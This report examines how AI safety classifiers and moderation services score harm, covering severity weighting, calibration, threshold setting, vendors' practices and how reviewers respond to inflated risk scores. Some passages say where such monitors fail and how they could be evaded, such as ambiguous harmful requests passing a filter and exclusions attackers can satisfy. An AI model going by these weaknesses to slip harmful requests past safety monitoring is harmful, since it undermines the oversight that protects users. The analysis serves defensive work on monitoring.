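In Lek and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's NemoGuard had almost the same average expected calibration error (ECE), 12.7% and 12.6%, but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. The difference probably comes from mistakes made with near certainty. A harmful request given a one-in-a-million probability of being harmful adds 13.8 to the total log loss, while the gap between confidence and correctness, on which ECE is based, cannot exceed 1 for a single verdict. Lek and colleagues therefore also counted how often each guard model was wrong with a confidence above 90%.

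ECE is even less informative when harm is rare. Take 100,000 made-up requests:

| Kind of request | Requests | Score | Harmful | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 0.001 | 99 | 0.1% |
| Ambiguous | 1,000 | 0.02 | 80 | 8% |

The ECE is 0.06%, far lower than for any guard model above. But a filter with a threshold of 1/21 lets all 1,000 ambiguous requests through. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the 80 harmful ones do as much damage as 1,600 false alarms, while blocking the whole group would have caused 920. The guard model is wrong about the only group worth blocking, but this hardly affects the ECE because the group makes up 1% of traffic.

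Errors can also cancel when both kinds of request fall in the same bin, as they do with ten equal bins. If the guard model gave the ordinary requests 0.0016 instead of 0.001, the ECE would be almost exactly zero, but the filter would still make all the same mistakes.

Benchmarks avoid the problem of rare harms by including many harmful cases, but their base rates can then be much higher than those in use. In Messoudi and Mansar's four safety datasets, between 44% and 67% of the cases were harmful. As with the half-harmful sample described earlier, scores calibrated for a base rate of 1% would look much too low on a balanced benchmark, and multiplying the odds by 99 would make them look perfect. A severity weight can therefore improve benchmark ECE while making the scores less accurate in use.

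### Choosing a threshold without trusting the score

A developer can instead limit the share of passed requests that are harmful, which Messoudi and Mansar call the false omission rate. They show that it equals the average score of the requests that pass, plus the average amount by which those scores understate the probability of harm. In the example above, that is 0.12% + 0.06% = 0.18%. If the scores are calibrated, letting through only requests with scores below 5% keeps the rate below 5%. Errors in scores above the threshold don't affect the rate.

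The researchers tried limits from 5% to 50% on six datasets, two of which covered search results rather than safety. Simple ways of choosing the threshold, such as setting it equal to the limit, broke the limit in about half of the cases where the researchers could measure the rate. Learn Then Test, a method that tries candidate thresholds in a fixed order, broke it in 7.8% of those cases. For each threshold, it counts the harmful cases among the labelled requests that would pass, then calculates the probability of a count that low if the true rate were exactly at the limit. It stops at the first threshold for which this probability is above 10%.

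Learn Then Test doesn't require calibrated scores, so it would work just as well with a severity-weighted classifier, even if nobody had recorded the weight. But it needs labelled requests from the traffic in question. Even if none of the labelled requests that pass is harmful, the developer needs 45 of them to certify that fewer than 5% of passing requests are harmful, 230 to certify fewer than 1%, and about 2,300 to certify fewer than 0.1%.

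The limit also has to suit the base rate. If 1% of requests are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing already meets a limit of 5%. The rate is also an average over everything that passes, so, like ECE, it can hide poor results in one group. In the example, the rate is only 0.18%, even though 8% of the ambiguous requests that passed were harmful.

When a filter's threshold is set by how bad each kind of error is, the requests just below the threshold are the ones to check first, because a small error in their scores is enough to change the decision. A safety team could label a separate sample of requests that scored between, say, 0.02 and 0.048. If clearly more than one in 21 were harmful, the team would have found the problem in the example, which neither ECE nor the false omission rate reveals. The clinical version of log loss described earlier applies a similar idea to comparing whole classifiers,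 since it covers only the range of thresholds that might apply.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same guard model with and without severity weighting and compared the calibration. The closest match is a pair of Nvidia guard models, Aegis Defensive and Aegis Permissive. Nvidia's annotators marked some examples as needing caution, which the Defensive model counts as unsafe and the Permissive model counts as safe.

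Liu and colleagues tested both versions. On ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless, the Defensive version's ECE was 20.5% and the Permissive version's was 8.2%. On HarmBench, where all prompts are harmful, the Defensive version's ECE was lower, at 50.5% compared with 59.4%. Averaged over all the prompt datasets, the two were almost the same (22.7% and 22.0%). An upward shift in the Defensive version's scores would produce this pattern. But the versions differ in their labels, not their loss, so there is no known weight to compare the shift with.

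A proper experiment would fine-tune a small language model and train a linear probe on the same requests, with weights of 1, 5, 20 and 100 on the harmful examples. It would repeat each run with several random seeds, keep the realistic base rate in the training data, and save the log-odds. If the theory holds, Platt scaling on held-out requests should give a scale of 1 at every weight and intercepts of 0, −1.61, −3.00 and −4.61, respectively. Intercepts closer to zero would again point to fading, and a scale below 1 only at the larger weights would suggest that the weighting caused overconfidence.

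The researchers could then correct each weighted model twice, once with the exact inverse and once with Platt scaling, and compare its log loss with that of the unweighted model after Platt scaling. Equal losses would mean that the correction had undone any damage the weight did to the probabilities. They should also compare the models' filtering at the same false-alarm rate, to see whether the weighted models catch anything that the unweighted model would miss with a moved threshold. In further runs, they could give each category of harm its own weight and check whether requests with the same score then have different rates of harm.

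The most useful part would be to apply the same corrections, unchanged, to jailbreaks, new formats and other languages. The medical experiments can't show whether a correction would still work on these inputs, because nobody alters X-rays to evade a classifier. The shift from a weight of 20 might stay at 3.00 on unfamiliar text, but if it shrank or grew, the inverse would make some of the scores worse.

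The test set would need many labelled requests near the threshold. With 1,000 of them, the researchers could distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 8%, but not reliably from one of 6%. Training would be less demanding than building the test set. Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion parameters on about 10,000 examples in 37 minutes, using a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, training with four weights and five seeds for each would take a little over 12 hours on the same card.

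## How deployed systems handle severity and scores

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published the losses they use to train their probes, and neither loss multiplies errors by the severity of the harm. The documentation for Google's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's moderation services describes the scores in some detail but not the training loss. When these companies account for severity, they mostly do it after training, through a threshold or a separate output.

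### Google DeepMind puts costs in the threshold

Kramár and colleagues train probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using log loss with equal weight on every example. They then choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted average of three kinds of error rate:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Missing an attack | 5 |
| False alarm on a near-harmful prompt, such as a question about how a past data breach worked | 2 |
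| False alarm on ordinary traffic | 50 |

The weights of 5 for missed cyberattacks and 50 for interrupting ordinary users apply to error rates, and ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million prompts, missing 1% of attacks means missing one, while a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 10,000 interruptions. At that base rate, one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. A missed attack and a false alarm would count equally only if one prompt in eleven were an attack.

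Kramár and colleagues say they chose the weights partly because attacks are rare. They want the probe to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but they accept occasional flags on near-harmful ones. Their validation data contain no near-harmful prompts, so the weight of 2 appears to affect only the final test score, not the threshold.

The researchers first tried a weight of 1 on misses and raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. For the probe they selected, the results on short prompts were:

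| Weight on misses | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% |

In a million prompts with 100 attacks, the change would stop about eight more attacks and cause about 4,900 more false alarms, or roughly 600 for each additional attack stopped. That is worthwhile if a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, as the weight of 5 implies at this base rate, but not if it is only as bad as 200, as the weight of 1 implies. The researchers settled on the weights after seeing the error rates, so the weights reflect which results they found acceptable more than any estimate of the damage an attack would do.

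The error weights also affect which probe the researchers keep. They train each design from 100 random starting points with an unweighted loss, then select the version with the lowest weighted error on validation data.

In the version with two thresholds, the larger model Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. The simplest way to choose those cases is to take a band of equal width on either side of a single threshold. The researchers got better results by trying many pairs of thresholds on validation data and recording the weighted error and computing cost of each pair. The best combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Sending even more cases to Flash made the results worse. (The paper gives the share of cases sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.)

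A search like this doesn't need calibrated scores, because it measures the errors at each pair of thresholds directly. If the costs changed, however, the researchers would have to repeat it on labelled data. Their main results are error rates and don't include a measure of calibration. The probe's scores probably overstate the risk in real traffic, because attacks are almost certainly much rarer there than in the training data.

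### Anthropic sets thresholds by flag rate

Another way to choose a threshold is to decide how much traffic the classifier may flag. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's classifiers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In most of their comparisons, they set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

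Flagging the 100 highest-scoring conversations out of 100,000 depends only on how the scores rank them. With a fixed severity weight, the developer would set a higher threshold and flag the same 100 conversations. Only a weight that varied between kinds of request could change which conversations the developer flags.

The drawback of setting a threshold by flag rate is that the developer can't tell from the rate how it is weighing missed harms against false alarms. If 2% of the conversations right at the threshold are harmful, the developer is treating a missed harm as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas if half are harmful, it is treating the two errors as equally bad. With uncalibrated scores, the developer would have to label conversations near the threshold to find out what share are harmful.

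A developer should also avoid resetting the threshold on live traffic to keep the flag rate constant. If attacks made up 0.5% of conversations, a classifier that could flag only 0.1% of conversations would miss at least four in five attacks. Setting the threshold on a fixed dataset such as WildChat lets the flag rate rise when attacks do.

Even without a wave of attacks, the flag rate will differ between datasets. Three of Anthropic's systems with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. The differences were larger for the cyber probe in a late 2026 paper by Alfano and colleagues. With its thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, it flagged 5.4% of benign test conversations and 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests, but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. If a company promised its customers a false-alarm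 rate of 5%, that could therefore be about nine times the actual rate for customers who used the model for ordinary coding.

### A loss that weights tokens

Anthropic's probe does use a weighted loss, but the weights solve a different problem. The probe has to score a conversation at every token as the reply appears, while each training label describes the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless text and only one becomes harmful. If every token has equal weight, log loss pushes the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5. That is a calibrated forecast of how the conversation will end, but Anthropic wants to know whether the harmful part has begun. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use

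loss = Σ w_t × (log loss at token t)

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's log-odds at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The sum in the second line runs over all scored tokens s. The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how much more weight high-scoring tokens get.

Take a made-up conversation with four scored tokens, whose log-odds are −4, −4, −4 and 2. The last token gets 99.3% of the weight, which has opposite effects on harmful and harmless conversations:

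| Label of the conversation | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.05 | 0.16 |
| Harmless | 0.55 | 2.11 |

In a harmful conversation, the low scores at the beginning now add almost nothing to the loss, while in a harmless one, a single confident false alarm accounts for nearly all of the loss. Cunningham and colleagues want to penalize false alarms heavily because one flag blocks the rest of the reply.

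Like the verdict-dependent penalties that made different probabilities share a score of 0.5, Anthropic's weights depend on the probe's own scores. But they don't depend on the label, and they always add up to 1. If the probe can't tell a group of conversations apart, and a fraction p of them are harmful, their expected loss is a weighted average of ordinary expected log losses, each of which is lowest at a score of p. A flexible enough probe can reach this minimum by scoring the early tokens near zero and raising its score to p once the evidence is complete. In theory, then, the highest score in a conversation is still a probability, even though the scores at early tokens aren't.

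The probe is linear, so it may be too simple to reach that minimum in practice. It also learned from another classifier's scores for the training conversations, so it would tend to reproduce any miscalibration in those scores.

Alfano and colleagues use nearly the same loss, but they also balance harmful and benign passages, so even perfectly learned scores would be far too high on real traffic.

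In Anthropic's final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two classifiers' log-odds:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × second classifier

In a month-long trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe had sent on.

If Anthropic had trained only the second classifier with a severity weight of 20, and the weight had its full effect, the final log-odds would increase by 0.45 × 3.00 = 1.35 for every case. Moving the threshold by 1.35 would cancel the increase. Overconfidence would be a bigger problem because it could change the order of the cases. If the second classifier's log-odds were all twice as large as they should be, that classifier would have twice as much influence on the total. A combined score therefore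 needs each classifier to rank cases well and the two classifiers' log-odds to be on suitable scales.

Cunningham and colleagues give the full loss for the probe but not for the second classifier, whose loss could include a severity weight. Their main results cover refusals, compute use and resistance to attacks, but not calibration.

### Google reports probability and severity separately

Google's services for accessing its Gemini models differ in how they handle severity. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone might be more likely to count as unsafe than one about a robot slashing someone, even though many people would consider the slashing more severe. Developers can choose to block content with a high, medium or low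 probability of being unsafe, but the filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

Google's cloud platform gives developers two scores between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* defines probability as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category, and severity as how great the harm would be if the content were harmful. Friendly insults can have a high probability and a low severity, while a historical discussion of violence can have the reverse. This is close to the approach used in decision theory, because a developer can combine the two scores according to how bad it considers each kind of error.

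Google's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample result that shows how this could work. Suppose a developer considers a missed harm 1, 5, 20 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm when its severity is negligible, low, medium or high. If the probability scores are calibrated, the thresholds follow from those ratios:

| Category in Google's sample | Probability score | Severity level | Threshold | Cheaper action |
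|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 0.95 | Medium | 0.048 | Block |
| Hate speech | 0.11 | Low | 0.17 | Pass |
| Harassment | 0.11 | Negligible | 0.50 | Pass |
| Sexually explicit | 0.23 | Negligible | 0.50 | Pass |

Google's default rule on the cloud platform checks the two scores separately and blocks a response if either the probability or the severity reaches the level the developer has chosen. At the strictest setting, the hate-speech rating alone would be enough to block the response, because its severity is low rather than negligible. At every setting, the rule also blocks high-severity content, however improbable the harm is. Developers can instead choose a method that uses only probability, which is the only option in the platform's web console.

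Using only probability can let through requests that are unlikely to be harmful but could cause severe harm. Google's sample labels a probability of 0.23 as negligible, and even the strictest setting lets negligible probabilities through. If the score is calibrated, no setting would block either the burglar-alarm request, which has a 5% chance of being harmful, or a request with a 5% chance of helping someone build a bomb.

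Developers can turn off automatic blocking and apply their own rules to the scores, although Google restricts this option for some users. Google doesn't tell developers the scores at which each severity level begins, although its samples include a severity of 0.28 labelled low and one of 0.31 labelled medium. It also doesn't explain whether a severity of 0.8 means twice as much harm as 0.4, which a developer would need to know before multiplying severity by probability. Google describes the probability score as a likelihood but doesn't publish a calibration test with that description.

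### Microsoft reports only severity

Microsoft classifies content on its Foundry platform as safe or as low, medium or high severity. The developer chooses the lowest level to flag. For example, a setting of medium flags both medium and high. (Microsoft's table calls the low setting the least restrictive, but by its own description that setting flags the most content.)

A severity level without a probability doesn't show how sure the classifier is. Suppose one message is certainly harmless, and another has an 85% chance of being harmless and a 15% chance of being a serious threat. If the system reports the most probable level, it will label both safe. A developer who considers a missed threat 20 times as bad as a false alarm would want to block the second message, but couldn't distinguish it from the first. Microsoft describes its system as a multiclass classifier, and such classifiers usually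 compute a probability for every class, but Microsoft doesn't explain how the system turns those probabilities into a level.

AssemblyAI, whose service moderates speech transcripts, instead reports the probability of each of three severity levels. If these are 70% for low, 20% for medium and 10% for high, and the developer considers the levels as bad as 1, 5 and 100 false alarms, the expected damage is 0.7 + 1 + 10 = 11.7 false alarms. A single label would hide the fact that most of this damage comes from the least probable level.

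Microsoft's *Transparency Note* recommends adjusting the severity cut-off to suit each product, with a lower one for children's games than for adults' games. It gives no general estimate of accuracy because results depend on the customer's data, and it suggests that customers start by testing 50 examples in each category. With a sample that small, if five examples were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly range from about 3% to 22%.

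Severity levels and probabilities measure different things, but developers who move between services may treat them as interchangeable. Jimstacy2 (2024), in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, asked how to convert OpenAI's scores into Microsoft's levels. A Microsoft employee replied that no direct mapping exists, but suggested a rough one in which scores above 0.7 correspond to high severity. This mapping would treat an obvious but mild insult as a severe harm, because the classifier would assign a high probability to its being an insult.

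*Beyond the Flag* (2026) divided OpenAI's self-harm scores for posts about suicide into four severity levels, with boundaries at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. The scores for neighbouring levels overlapped so much that no fixed threshold cleanly separated them. Scores still tended to rise with severity, perhaps because posts about suicide attempts are easier to recognise as self-harm.

### OpenAI's move to calibrated scores

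OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category of harm, and the company has changed its advice on how to read these scores. Its older documentation, reproduced in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard model, nonetheless listed OpenAI's service among baselines that return a "probability score".

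One reason for the warning may be how OpenAI collected training data for an early version. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found hateful threats in only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled. To find more examples, they had annotators label a mixture of random texts, high-scoring texts and texts scoring close to 0.5. For rare categories, this produced up to 22 times as many harmful examples.

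This would raise scores about as much as a severity weight of 22 if the extra examples resembled the others. But the selection depended on the previous model's scores, so the extra examples probably differed from the others, and a single inverse wouldn't correct every score.

OpenAI's 2022 system accounted for severity by scoring sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence separately from broad categories such as hate and violence. A developer could therefore set a lower threshold for hateful threats than for other hateful content without OpenAI having to decide how much worse the threats are.

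OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced "calibrated scores" that more accurately represent the probability of a policy violation, and promised that scores would be more consistent across future models. But the chart in the announcement shows AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful) against recall. AUPRC depends only on how a classifier ranks the test cases, so multiplying every case's predicted odds of harm by 20 would leave it unchanged. OpenAI didn't describe how it calibrated the scores or what base rate it assumed.

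OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports AUPRC for 13 categories but no calibration figures. OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model in 2024. All seven narrower categories have a lower AUPRC than the broad category they belong to, and most of them cover more severe harms. For example, AUPRC is 0.832 for harassment but 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of the difference may be because the narrower categories have fewer harmful examples in the test set, which tends to lower AUPRC. These results give no evidence that the scores are more reliable for more severe harms.

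OpenAI also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category, but its guide for developers doesn't give the thresholds. A developer in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* reported that the service had flagged an image for violence with a score of 0.35, so the thresholds aren't all 0.5. If that score was calibrated, flagging the image means counting a missed violent image as at least about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. OpenAI may therefore be factoring severity into the flags, but developers can't see how much.

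OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, describes each score as the model's "confidence" and advises developers not to treat scores as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that policies based on scores "may need recalibration over time" because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model. Mozilla.ai's documentation for a guardrail library repeats OpenAI's description on a page called *OpenAI Moderation* and advertises "calibrated scores". A developer who uses that library with a threshold of 1/21 is relying on calibration that OpenAI has announced but not supported with published figures. The developer could check the calibration by labelling cases near the threshold, but would need to repeat the check after each upgrade.

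## How people respond to inflated risk estimates

A filter can use a severity-weighted score of 0.51 correctly if its threshold accounts for the weighting. A person who sees the same score may read it as a 51% chance of harm, or learn from experience to discount it. Much of the evidence on how people respond comes from weather warnings. Forecasters also have a reason to overstate risk, since the public resents a missed storm more than a false alarm.

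### Rain forecasts that were too high

For years, when the US television network The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in *the weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012), blames viewers' demands. People don't mind if a forecast of rain is followed by a nice day, but they curse the forecaster if unexpected rain ruins their picnic.

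*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the network's forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months with rainfall records from nearby weather stations. When the same-day forecast was 20%, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2% overall, but it rained 18.0% of the time. This gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points in the colder months.

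A fixed severity weight would have produced a different pattern. Raising 5.5% to 20% multiplies the odds by 4.3, and a weight of 4.3 would also turn a 19% chance into a forecast of 50%. But the network's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so correcting every forecast by dividing its odds by 4.3 would have made those forecasts too low.

Bickel and Kim suspect that the forecasters' editing software distorted the probabilities. When a forecaster changed a description, such as from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", the software made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. It counted any chance of rain below 30% as dry weather, and apparently treated all such chances as nearly equivalent. People rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead. The problem there was the computer models, which often gave a 60% chance of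 rain and almost never 50%.

We can't tell from the data whether fear of complaints also played a part, but a network that preferred to overpredict rain would have had little reason to fix the software. Similarly, inflated scores from a safety classifier don't prove that someone applied a severity weight, so a safety team should compare scores with outcomes across the whole range before choosing a correction.

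### Warnings with and without a probability

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms make people ignore advice. In the experiment, which LeClerc (2014) details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, students played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

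A computer program advised salting whenever that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of these groups also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast. The analysis covered 354 people, and the researchers judged each decision by its expected cost, so luck with the weather didn't count:

| Program advises salting from | False alarms, as a share of warnings | Freezing nights without a warning | Cost per night, advice alone | Cost per night, advice and probability |
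|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 of 18 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 of 18 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 of 18 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 of 18 | $1,042 | $997 |

The 10% threshold is the closest to an inflated risk estimate. It implies that a missed freeze is nine times as bad as needless salting, when the true ratio in the game was four. Even so, anyone who always followed this overcautious advice would have had an expected cost of $963 a night, below the control group's average of $1,084. People who received the advice without a probability did no better than the control group, also averaging $1,084.

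Adding the probability helped much more than reducing false alarms. At the 20% threshold, it saved $59 a night, or about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment. Compliance, which LeClerc measured by comparing people's decisions with those of the control group, rose by about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust rose by about 0.4, but that could have been chance (p = 0.09). Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing a probability saved only $16, or 0.2 standard deviations, and had no statistically significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance.

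These false-alarm rates are low by the standards of AI oversight. If a safety team reviews everything above a threshold of 1/21, up to 95% of the alerts closest to the threshold will be false. The students also learned the temperature after every decision, so they experienced the consequences of misses as well as false alarms. A reviewer who sees only flagged requests never learns about the harmful ones that passed, so they might stop trusting the alerts sooner than the students did.

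*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found a similar advantage for probabilities in a more abstract game. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw a recommendation based on it, some saw both, and some saw neither. Recommendations worked better when they matched the choice that would have been best without a forecast. Probabilities were better at persuading students to make the other choice, because false alarms did more damage to trust in recommendations shown alone. Showing both captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the recommendations were calculated was no substitute for showing the probability.

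But a probability can discourage people from acting on a small risk. In an earlier version of the salting game, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) reports a similar problem. When the warning area included everywhere with at least a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions about sheltering at low probabilities and more at high ones, with no overall gain. When the minimum was 30%, seeing probabilities improved decisions overall.

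The burglar-alarm request is this kind of case, because its 5% chance of harm is just enough to justify blocking it. A reviewer who sees only "5%" may dismiss the risk. Bolton and Katok's results suggest showing the probability together with a recommended action, though the students in their study faced much higher risks, with an average loss probability of 50%.

### When the stated probability itself is too high

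Most of these experiments varied the advice and kept the probabilities accurate. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, changed the probabilities. Members of the British public decided how much to pay for protection against an extreme season, after seeing a forecast. For one group, the researchers displayed true risks of 15% to 40% as 60% to 85% and added a warning. This multiplies the odds by between 7 and 8.5, much as a severity weight of that size would. (The same group saw the two highest risks understated, so the distortion wasn't purely upward.)

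After nine seasons, people who had received inflated forecasts paid less for protection in response to a warning than people who had received accurate ones. This difference was small compared with the effect of the stated probability, and the first group still paid more when the forecast showed a higher risk. They apparently discounted the forecasts without working out how inflated they were.

This result is the most relevant to reviewers who read a weighted score as a probability. It suggests that experience alone won't correct their error, at least not within nine decisions. A professional who reviews hundreds of requests a week has far more opportunity to learn, but only if someone records how often each score was right.

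### Tornado warnings outside the laboratory

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and studies conflict on whether this makes people ignore them. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents within a month of a warning about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting, though they urge significant caution in interpreting this. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

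*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take it. False alarms made up 87% of warnings in the average respondent's county, so the surveys may have covered too few places with accurate warnings for a clear comparison.

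Residents often don't know how many tornado warnings are false. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People who review AI systems investigate each alert, so they will have a better idea of how many are false. The tornado surveys therefore probably apply more to users who see an occasional safety warning than to full-time reviewers.

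### Security analysts and the alerts they switch off

Security analysts are a closer match for those reviewers because they work through queues of alerts from automated rules and face attackers who try to avoid detection. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes earlier research on one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% had correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. In a separate interview study, analysts described false-positive rates close to 99%.

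When a rule raises too many false alarms, someone usually adds an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or account. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked these exclusions over nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

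The researchers consider each exclusion reasonable on its own, but nobody has a reason to look again at a rule that no longer raises an alert. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file locations by choosing a suitable filename.

A safety team could make the same mistake with burglar-alarm questions. After 50 harmless ones in a row, a tired reviewer might ask the developer to exempt any request that mentions moving into a new house. Burglars could then get answers by mentioning a new house, and the team would no longer see the requests that might show the exemption was a mistake. The team wouldn't need the exemption if the displayed score were lowered to 5% and reviewers understood why a 5% risk was worth their time.

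The study doesn't show that inflated scores lead to exclusions, because when attacks are this rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Sigma's maintainers also respond to reports from many organisations rather than working through a single queue. The study measured changes to rules, not analysts' attention. It is good evidence that exceptions accumulate once people start making them, but weaker evidence about why reviewers start.

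### A thousand requests with a score of 0.51

Suppose a safety team receives 1,000 requests like the burglar-alarm question, each with the score of 0.51 that a severity weight of 20 produces. A manager who reads the score as a probability expects 510 harmful requests, but reviewers will find about 50. If each review takes six minutes and each harmful request needs another two hours of investigation, the staffing plan will be badly wrong:

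| | Manager's plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510 | 50 |
| Hours of review | 100 | 100 |
| Hours of investigation | 1,020 | 100 |
| Total hours | 1,120 | 200 |

At 40 hours a week, the manager plans for 28 people when five would be enough. If the team has only five people, the error could cause harm instead of waste. The manager would calculate that five reviewers can handle only about 179 of the 1,000 requests, when they have time for all of them. The manager might then leave the other 821 unreviewed, and about 41 of those would be harmful.

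Errors in confidence can also change how many cases reach reviewers, as the tests of UniGuard with and without its confidence penalty showed.

The error is even larger if someone adds up scores to estimate how common harm is. Suppose the other 99,000 requests that month each had a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The severity weight raises their scores to about 0.02, so together they add 1,943 to the total. The estimate for the month is then about 2,450 harmful requests, compared with a true expected number of 149. Most of the excess comes from requests that nobody would think of reviewing. Comparisons over time would be less distorted. If the chance of harm doubled for every request, the estimate would rise by about 83% rather than 100%.

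Reviewers who expect to find about ten harmful requests in their first 20 reviews will typically find one. Some may conclude that the classifier is broken and start to skim. Others may trust the score over their own judgement and mark doubtful requests as harmful, which would contaminate the labels the developer needs for recalibration. If the displayed probability were 5%, reviewers would still find 19 harmless requests for every harmful one, but they would expect that ratio.
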